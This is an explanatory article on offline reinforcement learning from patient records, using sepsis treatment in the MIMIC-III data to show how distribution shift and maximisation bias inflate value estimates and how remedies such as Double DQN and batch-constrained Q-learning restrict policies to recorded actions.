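# Distribution Shift and Value Overestimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Clinical Decisions

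## Learning treatment decisions from patient records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions, where each decision changes the situation for the next one. Usually, a program tries actions, observes the results, and tries to learn a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the total reward over the whole sequence. In offline reinforcement learning, the program can't try actions and must learn its rule only from a fixed set of recorded decisions and outcomes.

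Hospitals produce patient records as a by-product of ordinary care. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports that the share of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States with a basic digital record system rose from 9.4 to 75.5 percent between 2008 and 2014. Researchers hope to use these records to find a treatment rule better than current practice, without experimenting on anyone. But a better rule has to differ from current practice in some cases, and the records hold the least information about the treatments it would choose in those cases. Estimates of how well those treatments would work can be far too high.

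### States, actions and values

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, build it from a handful of elements, which in a hospital look like this:

- The state $s$ describes the patient at one moment (blood pressure, laboratory results, age and so on).
- The action $a$ is the treatment over the next interval.
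- The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number that scores the immediate result.
- The transition probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that a patient in state $s$ who receives $a$ will next be in state $s'$.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay before it arrives.
- The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. It is the thing to be learned.

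The Markov assumption is that the present state and action are enough to predict the next state, without the earlier history. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, point out that this is less restrictive than it seems, because one can always define the state so that it summarises the history. Whoever defines the state must then decide what history to include. For a patient on a blood-pressure drug, for example, they must decide whether the last dose is enough or the total since admission matters too.

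The quantity at the centre of everything that follows is the action value, or Q-value. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. If someone handed over the correct Q-values of the best possible policy, written $Q^*$, the problem would be solved, since the best treatment in any state is simply the one with the highest value. The Bellman optimality equation links the optimal values at one step to those at the next:

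$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The left side is the value of giving treatment $a$ now. It equals the immediate reward $r(s,a)$ plus the expected value of the best action at the next step, discounted by $\gamma$. The $\max$ selects the highest value among the actions $a'$ available at that step, and the sum averages this value over the possible next states $s'$, weighting each by its probability under $T$.

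Q-learning, the most common method, turns the equation into a procedure. It starts from arbitrary estimates and goes through recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. For each step, it computes the equation's right-hand side from its current estimates and moves its estimate for the recorded state and action towards the result. Suppose a patient receives fluid, the reward is 0, and the highest current estimate in the next state is 60. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $0 + 0.99 \times 60 = 59.4$, and an estimate of 50 moves part of the way up to it.

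The 60 in this example is itself an estimate. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping, and it lets information about a late outcome travel back, step by step, to early decisions. The record supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$ for this update, but $a'$ comes from a maximum over every permitted action in the next state, including any that no clinician ever chose there.

When there are few states, the estimates fit in a table. When many continuous measurements describe the patient, researchers usually train a neural network to produce the estimates. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) used a network that took 48 numbers per patient and output a value for every possible action. Researchers use such networks because they generalise from similar patients. The networks output a value for any treatment, whether it is common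 or untried.

### Learning without new trials

In online reinforcement learning, the current policy acts, the algorithm updates it using the resulting data, and the updated policy acts again. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can also learn from actions that another policy chose, typically from the stored experience of older versions of the same policy. Most off-policy training still collects new experience as it goes. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call "batch" reinforcement learning, the data set is fixed before training starts.

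In principle, an off-policy algorithm is easy to convert to offline use by filling its replay buffer with the records and setting the number of new trials to zero. Levine and colleagues warn that not all such methods then work. Riachi and colleagues restate the classical guarantee for Q-learning, which is that a table of estimates converges to the optimal values if every state-action pair occurs infinitely often. A fixed archive cannot meet this condition.

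Online algorithms collect the missing experience by exploring, for instance by occasionally taking a random action. In intensive care, that would mean giving an arbitrary dose of a powerful drug to someone who may be dying. Levine and colleagues think that using even a fully trained policy would be difficult for clinicians, and that using a partly trained one is out of the question. Riachi and colleagues call evaluating policies on patients "infeasible or even unethical". Randomised trials also test treatments on patients, but they compare a few treatments that already have some evidence behind them, whereas exploration would need a great many trials of treatments with none.

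The rule or habit that produced the actions in the patient records is called the behaviour policy. In a hospital, nobody wrote this policy down, and it is simply the combined pattern of what the clinicians did. If, for example, 700 of 1,000 patients in much the same state received no blood-pressure drug, the behaviour policy gives "no drug" a probability of 0.7 in that state. The support of the behaviour policy is the set of state-action pairs that it produces with more than negligible probability. If only 2 of the 1,000 patients received the highest dose, that dose is at the edge of the support or outside it, depending on the threshold for "negligible". An action is out-of-distribution for a state if the records rarely or never show it in that state.

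Distribution shift is the difference between the states and actions in the records and those that the learned policy would produce. It starts with actions and spreads to states. If a policy withholds fluid from patients who always received it in the records, those patients will, a few hours later, be in conditions that the records do not contain. Levine and colleagues regard this as the fundamental difficulty of the field. Ordinary machine learning relies on new cases resembling the training cases, but offline reinforcement learning aims to act differently from the recorded decisions, so it must estimate what would have happened under different treatment.

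### The sepsis task

Most of the clinical work in this area studies sepsis treatment, which will serve as the running example. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. Patients lose effective blood volume and their vessels widen, so blood pressure drops. Clinicians give intravenous fluids, which restore volume, and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the vessels and raise the pressure. They track organ failure with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which rises as more organs fail or fail more severely.

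How much fluid and vasopressor to give a patient in septic shock, and when, is an open question. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, explains that doctors traditionally give fluids until they bring no further improvement, then vasopressors if the patient is still in shock. It puts hospital mortality in septic shock above 40 percent and notes that the balance between the two treatments remains in dispute. Fluid can also do harm later, when it collects in the tissues and organs begin to fail. Reinforcement learning is meant for decisions like this, where the harm may appear days afterwards.

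The data come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It covers 38,597 adult patients admitted between 2001 and 2012. Staff entered the data during routine care, as Johnson and colleagues stress, and nobody chose a treatment in order to learn from it. A larger successor, MIMIC-IV, holds 94,458 intensive care stays according to *M3*, an article about tools for querying it, but MIMIC-III shaped the task.

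The best-known version is the "AI Clinician" of Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They took 17,083 admissions and divided up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis into four-hour steps. For each step they recorded 48 variables, and they grouped similar patient conditions into 750 states. An action combines the total fluid given in the four hours with the highest vasopressor dose. Each has five levels, one for no dose and four for the quartiles of the doses that clinicians gave, which makes 25 actions. The reward is 0 until the last step, then +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not.

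A single patient's record then looks like the example below. Its values are invented, and it shows only three of the variables. The dose ranges come from Komorowski and colleagues, with fluid in millilitres per four hours and vasopressor in micrograms per kilogram per minute.

| Step | State $s$ | Action $a$ | Reward $r$ | Next state $s'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SOFA 7, mean pressure 58, lactate 4.1 | fluid over 530, no vasopressor | 0 | state at step 2 |
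| 2 | SOFA 8, mean pressure 61, lactate 3.8 | fluid 180–530, vasopressor 0.08–0.22 | 0 | state at step 3 |
| 3 | SOFA 7, mean pressure 68, lactate 2.6 | fluid 50–180, vasopressor up to 0.08 | 0 | state at step 4 |
| 4 | SOFA 5, mean pressure 74, lactate 1.7 | fluid 1–50, no vasopressor | +100 | end: survived |

Each row is one training example. Counted from the first step with $\gamma = 0.99$, this patient's discounted return is $0.99^3 \times 100$, or about 97. The reward gives little information about any single decision. The vasopressor at step 2 may have helped the patient survive, and the large volume of fluid at step 1 may have harmed them, but only comparison with many other patients could separate the two effects.

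Real records are longer. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses patient histories of up to 20 steps, with an average of 13. The discount factor starts to matter at that length. The paper's factor of 0.95 reduces a reward 13 steps away to about half its size, while the 0.99 used by Komorowski and colleagues leaves 88 percent of it.

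Raghu and colleagues tried to make the reward more informative. They gave +15 for survival or −15 for death at the end of a stay, and at every earlier step a small reward based on changes in SOFA and in lactate, a blood marker of tissues short of oxygen. Their formula gives about +0.46 for the move from step 1 to step 2 in the table, because the small fall in lactate outweighs the one-point rise in SOFA. That weighting is medically debatable. Riachi and colleagues object that these intermediate rewards lack the mathematical form that would guarantee the same best policy as rewarding survival alone, so an algorithm could optimise the markers in ways that harm the patient.

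Other parts of the set-up vary as well. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) uses one-hour steps, and *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) uses 30 actions. The definition of survival also differs. Komorowski and colleagues counted deaths up to 90 days after admission to intensive care, while Raghu and colleagues counted only deaths before discharge, so a patient who went home and died on day 60 counts as a death only in the first data set. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the 25-action grid, on 19,418 patients from MIMIC-III. But the grid is a convention, and policy values from different papers are rarely directly comparable.

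### Imitation as the baseline

A much simpler method, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict the clinician's choice among the 25 actions from the patient's state, then uses the prediction as the policy. It needs no rewards, Bellman equation or estimates of what untried treatments would do. Since it mostly recommends what trained clinicians commonly did for similar patients, anyone proposing a more elaborate method ought to show that it outperforms behaviour cloning.

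Even when every recorded action is optimal, a cloned policy's mistakes can compound. Levine and colleagues give a bound for a model trained on such records that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data. Over $H$ steps, the best available guarantee on the expected number of mistakes grows with $H^2\epsilon$. The guarantee would improve to $H\epsilon$ if the model could train on the states its own decisions lead to, with the right action supplied for each, but that would require letting the model treat patients. In a hypothetical case with 13 steps and a 1 percent error rate, the two guarantees are 1.69 and 0.13 mistakes, ignoring constants. They differ because one early mistake can take the patient into a condition absent from the training data, where the 1 percent rate no longer holds and further mistakes may follow until the end. These are worst-case figures, and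 a stay of only 13 steps limits how many mistakes can accumulate.

The more serious objection is that cloning ignores what happened to the patient, a limitation that *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* attributes to supervised methods in general. A dose that preceded a death counts as much as one that preceded a recovery. This matters in sepsis, where Komorowski and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians' treatment falls short of the best possible and that current dosing of fluids and vasopressors probably harms some patients. Clinicians also disagree with one another, which helps a learning algorithm because it can compare the outcomes of similar patients who received different treatments.

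Reinforcement learning can in principle also combine parts of different records. Suppose one patient receives a good early treatment, improves, and then dies after a poor later decision, while a second patient reaches the same improved state and survives under better care. Cloning copies both sequences. Under the Bellman equation, the value of the first patient's early treatment depends on the best continuation available from the improved state, which is the second patient's. The resulting policy combines the first patient's early treatment with the second patient's later care, although no clinician in the data carried out that whole course.

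*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on robotic manipulation, maze navigation and Atari games. Offline reinforcement learning did significantly better under certain common conditions, such as rare rewards or data of uneven quality. On long problems, it could beat cloning even when only the cloning model had expert data. The result is encouraging for medicine because the sepsis records have rare rewards and presumably uneven decisions. However, researchers can test a finished policy in a maze or game by running it, which is much harder to do safely with patients. The gain also depends on good actions appearing in the data, since no algorithm can discover a treatment from records in which nobody tried it.

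## Why estimated values run too high away from the data

A learning algorithm assigns a value even to a treatment that no clinician gave, and that value is often too high. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called the underlying problem extrapolation error, meaning the error of a value function at state-action pairs for which it has little or no data. This error can make an estimate too high or too low. Q-learning turns it into overestimation, an estimated value above what the policy would really obtain, because the algorithm picks the highest estimate at each step and uses it to estimate the values of earlier steps.

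### Estimates for unrecorded actions

Suppose clinicians gave patients in a single state doses 0, 1 and 2 of a drug, with values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale from −1 (certain death) to +1 (certain survival). The line $\hat{Q} = 0.1 + 0.2 \times \text{dose}$ passes exactly through all three points and predicts 0.9 for dose 4. If dose 4 is toxic and its true value is −0.6, the prediction is too high by 1.5, three quarters of the whole scale. Testing the line on more patients from the same hospital would not reveal the error, because none of them received dose 4.

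A neural network can fit curves that a straight line cannot, but training determines its outputs only near the recorded pairs. Elsewhere, they depend on the network's design and initial parameters. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on goal-reaching tasks, found that value functions built as ordinary multilayer networks generalised too freely under several offline algorithms, and that another architecture generalised much more accurately. However, no design can supply the fact that dose 4 is toxic if it is missing from the data.

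Estimated values can run too high away from the data even in a plain table, which does not generalise at all. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a fixed data set converges to the optimal values of a substitute decision process. In that process, the transition probabilities are the frequencies in the records, and every unrecorded action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial estimate. If the table starts at 0, an untried treatment still has the value 0 when training ends, so it ranks first for a patient so ill that every recorded treatment has a negative value.

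The paper attributes extrapolation error to three related causes. The first is absent data, as with dose 4. The second is model bias, which arises because the records give only observed frequencies, and these are subject to chance. If only two patients received a dose and both survived, the dose looks perfectly safe. The third is training mismatch, which can arise even with enough data. The usual fitting procedure minimises the average squared error over the recorded steps. Common actions dominate that average, so a network can fit them closely and still be inaccurate for the actions that the learned policy prefers.

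Estimated values can be too high away from the data even when every recorded action is optimal, as a two-state example from the same paper shows. Action $a_1$ earns a reward of 1 in state $s_0$, and everything else earns 0. The best policy takes $a_1$ in $s_0$, which leads to $s_1$, and then takes $a_0$ to return to $s_0$. The records contain one example of each step. A method that estimates an action's value from the recorded states in which someone took it therefore has one example per action, and gives each action the same value in both states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, these values are about 50.3 for $a_1$ and 49.7 for $a_0$, and both are correct for the recorded pairs. But the method also rates $a_1$ above $a_0$ in $s_1$, where nobody took $a_1$, so the resulting policy always chooses $a_1$.

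### The maximum selects upward errors

If Q-learning averaged its estimates over the actions, errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. It takes the maximum instead. Suppose the actions in a state have true values $q_1, \dots, q_n$, and the estimates $\hat{Q}_i$ are each correct on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[\hat{Q}_i] = q_i$. The largest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for any particular action $j$, and therefore

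$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat{Q}_i\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat{Q}_j] = q_j \quad \text{for every } j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat{Q}_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i q_i .$$

The inequality is strict if another action's estimate sometimes exceeds the best action's. The resulting overestimate is called maximisation bias. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the highest one is probably highest partly because of its error. The same effect in auctions is called the winner's curse. The chosen action may also not be the best one, so the policy's real value can be lower than $\max_i q_i$, which widens the gap between the estimated and real values.

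As a second constructed example, suppose that all 25 actions of the sepsis task are equally good in some state. Their estimated values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.025, again on the scale from −1 to 1. These estimates are quite accurate, since 0.025 corresponds to 1.25 percentage points of survival. The largest of 25 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.97, so the highest estimate is on average about $1.97 \times 0.025 \approx 0.05$ too high. This would do no harm for a single decision, because every choice is equally good.

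With missing data the errors are much larger than 0.025, and taking the maximum has the same effect on them. In the dose example, it selects dose 4 at 0.9. If the line had erred in the other direction and put a useful dose at −0.9, the policy would have missed that dose, but no inflated value would have entered the calculation. Because of this asymmetry, errors with no upward tendency can produce what Fujimoto and colleagues call a "persistent overestimation bias".

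### Bootstrapping carries the excess to earlier states

Training then uses this maximum to compute the target for the previous step. Suppose a patient received an ordinary treatment that produced no immediate reward, then arrived in the state from the dose example. With a discount factor of 0.99, the training target for that treatment is $0.99 \times 0.9 \approx 0.89$. If dose 2 is actually the best option, the correct target is about 0.50. The learned policy would give dose 4 next, so its actual return would be about −0.59.

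The inflated value now belongs to a state-action pair that the records do contain. Even thousands of examples of that ordinary treatment may not help, because the error is in what is assumed to follow it. A discount factor of 0.99 hardly reduces the error over a hospital stay. In a simple chain of states, the estimate ten steps earlier would still be about 0.81, against a real result of −0.54.

In the example with 25 equally good actions, every step adds an error of its own. A 72-hour record in four-hour steps allows 18 backups, counting one maximum per step. At the last step the maximum is 0.049 too high. The step before inherits 99 percent of that excess and adds another 0.049, and so on back to the first step, where the total is

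$$0.049 \times \big(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{17}\big) = 0.049 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{18}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 0.8 .$$

If we ignore discounting, a true value of 0 means an even chance of survival, while an estimate of 0.8 would put the chance at 90 percent. This overestimate occurs even though every action is in the data and every single estimate is right on average. The example assumes conditions that make the bias large. The bias would be smaller if the 25 errors had a large part in common, because that part would not affect which estimate is highest. It would also be smaller if one treatment were clearly best, because the others would rarely overtake it. The 0.8 illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate of the error in any actual sepsis model.

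Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, express the accumulation in general form. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the distance between the estimate after $k$ rounds of updating and the optimal value $Q^*(s,a)$. Let $\delta_k(s,a)$ be the new error from round $k$, the distance between the fitted value and the target it should have matched. Then

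$$\zeta_k(s,a) \;\le\; \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

The total error is at most the new error $\delta_k$ plus the largest discounted old error over the possible next actions. If the new error never exceeds 0.05, the discount factor is 0.99 and the process has no fixed end, the bound allows a total error of $0.05/(1-0.99) = 5$. Training directly reduces $\delta_k$ only at recorded state-action pairs, but the maximum over $a'$ also includes unrecorded ones.

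The same paper illustrates how errors spread, using a small grid. The task is to get from the top left corner to the bottom left, but the behaviour policy mostly travels to the bottom right, with a little random exploration. Under standard Q-learning, large errors arise in the rarely visited part of the grid and then spread until the estimates are poor even where data are plentiful.

### Why new trials correct the error

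An online algorithm makes the same mistakes but soon corrects them, because it tries the actions it overestimates. Suppose it estimates the value of dose 4 at 0.9 and therefore gives it, and each round of trials moves the estimate halfway towards the true value of −0.6. After one round the estimate is 0.15, below the 0.5 of dose 2, so the policy stops choosing dose 4. Later updates carry the lower value back to earlier states. Overestimation can even be useful online, since it leads the policy to try actions about which little is known. Fujimoto and colleagues compare this to the strategy of "optimism in the face of uncertainty". Underestimates last longer, because a policy without deliberate exploration never tries the action it undervalues.

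When a policy trained offline prefers dose 4, no patient is given dose 4 as a result. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) makes the same point about the update rule, which would need a new state-action pair and its reward to correct the estimate. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026), which applies offline learning to the MIMIC-III sepsis data, describes the result as permanent overestimation of poor actions. The overestimation doesn't show up during training either, because progress is usually measured by the distance between the estimates and their targets. When the targets contain the inflated values, the estimates can match them perfectly.

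### The shift in actions and the shift in states

Distribution shift affects both actions and states, and the two shifts cause errors at different times. The shift in actions corrupts the targets during training, because only the next action $a'$ in a Q-learning update comes from outside the records, so the algorithm evaluates unfamiliar actions in familiar states.

The shift in states appears only when someone uses the policy and its treatments bring patients into conditions absent from the records. The policy may choose badly there even if all its values for recorded states are correct. This shift does not inflate the training targets, because every update starts from a recorded state.

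A bound in Kumar and colleagues' paper keeps the two apart. It limits how far the result can be from the optimal value when the algorithm chooses among a set of policies $\Pi$. Leaving out a term for good policies that $\Pi$ excludes, it reads

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; C(\Pi)\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\Big[\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\delta(s,a)\big]\Big].$$

The expression in brackets takes states from the records ($\mu$) but actions from the policies in $\Pi$, so it grows with the shift in actions. The factor $C(\Pi)$, the concentrability coefficient, measures how much more often those policies could visit a state than the records do. It equals 1 if $\Pi$ contains only the behaviour policy, and it can be infinite if a policy leads to states that never appear in the records. At a discount factor of 0.99, the first factor is 9,900. The bound is far too loose to predict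 the error of a particular model, but it shows that a separate factor for the states remains even when the actions are limited.

### Double DQN and larger data sets

Maximisation bias has a well-known remedy. DQN, the deep Q-network, is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. Double DQN, which Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver published in 2016, splits the maximum into two jobs. One network, with parameters $\theta$, selects the next action, and a second, with parameters $\theta'$, supplies its value:

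$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \, Q_{\theta'}\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_{\theta}(s',a')\big).$$

In the example with 25 equally good actions, using the second network to estimate the value of the action chosen by the first reduces the average excess from 0.05 to zero if the two networks have independent errors. An action chosen because the first network overestimated it is then no more likely than any other to be overestimated by the second. In practice the reduction is smaller, because the second network is an older copy of the first and has learned from the same data.

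Double Q-learning does little to correct the estimate for dose 4. Two lines fitted to doses 0, 1 and 2 both give about 0.9 for dose 4, so the second estimate has the same error as the first. The error arises because the data contain no examples of dose 4, and both networks learn from those data. Clipped double Q-learning goes further and takes the lower of two estimates. This helps where the networks disagree, but if they give 0.9 and 0.85, the lower estimate is still 1.45 above the true value. TD3, the standard algorithm that Kumar and colleagues used for comparison, takes this minimum and still failed on data from a near-optimal policy.

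Collecting more records reduces ordinary estimation error. When Zhang and colleagues fitted linear regressions to growing numbers of observations, the line moved closer to the true relationship and its uncertainty band narrowed. But the improvement depends on where the observations fall. Ten thousand more patients on doses 0, 1 and 2 would only confirm the line that predicts 0.9 for dose 4. A million records will help if clinicians give dose 4 to one patient in 10,000, because about 100 such patients will be included, but there will be none if clinicians never give it.

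*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the corresponding distinction in theory. In a coverage failure, the model could represent the right values, but the data miss the region that matters. In a misspecification failure, the data are adequate, but the model has the wrong form. A richer model fixes only misspecification. For poor coverage, the paper recommends data from the missing region or a more exploratory behaviour policy, but clinicians cannot freely experiment on patients. Records from a second hospital with different dosing habits could therefore be more useful than another ten years of records from the first.

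### The founding experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the failure on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward. They used DDPG, a standard off-policy algorithm for continuous actions such as the force on a joint. Its critic network estimates action values, and its actor network learns to output the action with the highest estimated value. In each experiment, one DDPG agent produced the data by acting, and another learned from that data without acting. The data sets differed as follows.

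| Data set | How the acting agent produced it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | everything it experienced in 1 million training steps, with strong random noise on its actions | wide variety of states and actions |
| Concurrent | its experience over 1 million training steps with weaker noise, available to both agents as they trained | identical data for both agents |
| Imitation | 1 million steps by an agent that had finished training | expert decisions with little variety |

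The agent that did not act performed much worse than the acting agent on all three data sets. Its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The paper presents these results as learning curves rather than a table of scores, but the performance gaps are wide, and the concurrent experiment showed a gap in every trial.

That concurrent result is the most informative because both agents ran the same algorithm on the same data, so neither a general weakness in the algorithm nor a lack of good examples can explain the difference. The acting agent's estimates stayed stable because its own policy generated the data, so when it overvalued an action, the next trials showed the real result. The other agent overvalued different actions, which the acting agent did not try. The agent trained on expert data soon moved away from the expert's actions towards ones with inflated estimates, and failed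 to learn the task.

Another experiment in the paper directly varied the policy's distance from the data. It used the paper's proposed method, which keeps the policy's actions near recorded ones and has a setting for how far they may stray. As the researchers loosened that setting on expert data, performance fell and the value estimates became less stable. This is close to a dose-response relationship between distance from the data and error.

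To examine how the amount and type of data affect the failure, Kumar and colleagues then trained SAC, another actor-critic algorithm, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The resulting policy earned negative returns, while its estimated values, plotted on a logarithmic scale, were enormous. Training on more of the same expert data did not close the gap between estimated and actual returns. This is evidence against ordinary overfitting, which usually shrinks as data grow.

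They also made data sets of one million steps each from a random policy, a partly trained one and a near-optimal one, and averaged their results over five training runs. The standard algorithm often did well on the random data and failed on the near-optimal data. A random policy tries every action with equal probability, so no action is out-of-distribution, whereas data from a near-optimal policy rarely show what happens after a mistake. The three policies also visit different states, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the actions, but the result agrees with the grid example and with the recursion above. For medicine, it implies that the more consistently clinicians follow good practice, the less one can learn from their records about the alternatives.

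The robots in these experiments choose from a continuous range of actions, and Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that this contributes to extrapolation error. The sepsis task has only 25 actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) repeated the test on Atari games, where the actions are a short list of joystick and button commands. With data from a single behaviour policy, the existing algorithms did worse than that policy and worse than DQN trained online. The algorithms with the strongest results also had stable value estimates, though this is only a correlation. The Atari results show that having few actions to choose from does not prevent the failure.

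### How much of the failure comes from value error

By 2024 some researchers thought the field had focused too much on value estimates. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) separated three possible weak points: learning the values, deriving a policy from them, and choosing good actions in states that appear only when the policy runs. They tested three value-learning methods with three ways of deriving a policy in eight simulated environments, varying the amount of data for each stage.

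How the policy was derived often mattered more than how the values were learned. One common approach imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated values. Another shifts the policy's action towards higher value and penalises it for departing from the recorded actions. The second approach was better or about as good in 15 of 16 settings. In one of them, a running task with identical value learning, it scored 131 on average, compared with 78 for the first. Park and colleagues also found that policies were often very good on states like those in the data and lost most of their performance in unfamiliar ones. This loss comes from the shift in states, which more accurate values for recorded states would not remove.

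These results are consistent with the founding experiments, because all three value-learning methods avoid the original fault of taking a maximum over unrecorded actions when computing a target. The study therefore examines what limits performance once the worst value error is under control. Uncontrolled distribution shift can cause "catastrophic value overestimation", according to the study. The preferred way of deriving a policy relies on small continuous changes to an action, so it does not apply directly to a grid of 25 dose combinations.

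A year later, much the same group found a value problem that can arise even when no actions are missing from the data. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained behaviour cloning and three offline reinforcement learning methods on up to a billion steps from four simulated robot tasks, about a thousand times the usual amount. They made sure the data covered what the tasks required. None of the methods solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the hardest. Networks up to 35 times larger improved some results but did not solve the problem. The researchers suspected that the cause was the horizon, the number of steps over which errors can accumulate.

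To test this, they built a combination lock environment, a line of states with two actions in each. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The data covered both actions evenly. The researchers compared ordinary DQN, which bootstraps from the next step, with a version that adds up the rewards of 64 recorded steps before it bootstraps. On a lock with 512 states, this reduces the number of bootstrapping steps from 512 to about 8. Both versions matched their own training targets about equally well, but ordinary DQN's estimates were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the end of the lock.

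The locks had between 256 and 4,096 states, whereas a sepsis record has about 20 steps at most. Accumulation over time is therefore probably a smaller part of the problem in intensive care than in these experiments, and missing actions a larger part. Bootstrapping less often also means relying on rewards recorded over several steps. Those rewards reflect what the clinicians did next, so the learned policy gets no credit for a better continuation within those steps. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such methods assume nearly optimal behaviour over short segments of the data. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon can remove information needed to identify the best policy.

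Work from 2026 treats value learning and policy derivation as connected weak points. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) accepts that deriving the policy often decides the final performance, but still regards value learning as the bottleneck on long problems. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training a policy to maximise the critic's estimates amplifies the critic's errors. It proposes a policy that generates candidate actions resembling the recorded ones, then uses the critic to choose among them. Its main limitation is that it can hardly propose a valuable action that is missing from the records or extremely rare in them.

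## Restricting the policy to recorded actions

In the earlier example, dose 4 ranked first with an estimate of 0.9, although no clinician had given it. The most direct remedy is to leave such actions out of the comparison, both when choosing a treatment and when computing training targets. The remaining estimates can still be wrong, but each is based on data from at least some patients who received the treatment.

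### Discrete BCQ

Fujimoto and colleagues called their version of this idea batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ. They wrote it for robots with continuous actions. It trains a model that generates actions resembling the recorded ones, draws several candidates, adjusts each slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. When there are only a few possible actions, a network can simply output the probability of each, so sampling is unnecessary. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced a discrete version on that basis. It works as follows:

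1. Estimate the behaviour policy. A network $G$ learns to predict the clinician's action from the patient's state, exactly as in behaviour cloning.
2. Drop unlikely actions. In each state, divide every action's probability by that of the most likely action, and keep only the actions whose ratio exceeds a threshold $\tau$.
3. Maximise over the rest. Both the policy and the training targets use the highest estimated value among the remaining actions.

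Written out, the set of permitted actions and the training target are

$$\mathcal{A}_\tau(s) = \Big\{a : \frac{G(a \mid s)}{\max_{\hat a} G(\hat a \mid s)} > \tau \Big\}, \qquad \text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_\tau(s')} Q(s',a').$$

In practice, the algorithm computes this maximum as in Double DQN. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. As the threshold approaches 1, only the most common action remains, so the policy imitates the clinicians.

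A larger version of the dose example shows how the threshold works. It has 1,000 patients in the same state, 50 of whom received dose 3. All the numbers are made up.

| Dose | Patients | Estimated probability $G$ | Ratio to most likely | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 250 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.7 |
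| 4 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

The network gives dose 4 a probability of 0.01 although nobody received it, because the usual output layer never produces an exact zero. With $\tau = 0$ the policy chooses dose 4, whose true value is −0.6. With $\tau = 0.05$ it chooses dose 3, with $\tau = 0.3$ dose 2, and with $\tau = 0.45$ dose 1. The target for the previous step falls as $\tau$ rises. The choice between 0.05 and 0.3 depends on whether the true value of dose 3 is 0.7. If it is, using 0.3 lowers the value for these patients by 0.2, which is equivalent to 10 percentage points of survival.

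Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in a deterministic process, where an action in a given state always has the same consequence, a policy is free of extrapolation error if and only if it stays within the recorded state-action pairs. They also proved that, in such a process, the restricted form of Q-learning does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. But two patients in the same recorded state can respond differently to the same dose, so a restricted policy can still favour a dose because a few patients happened to recover after receiving it.

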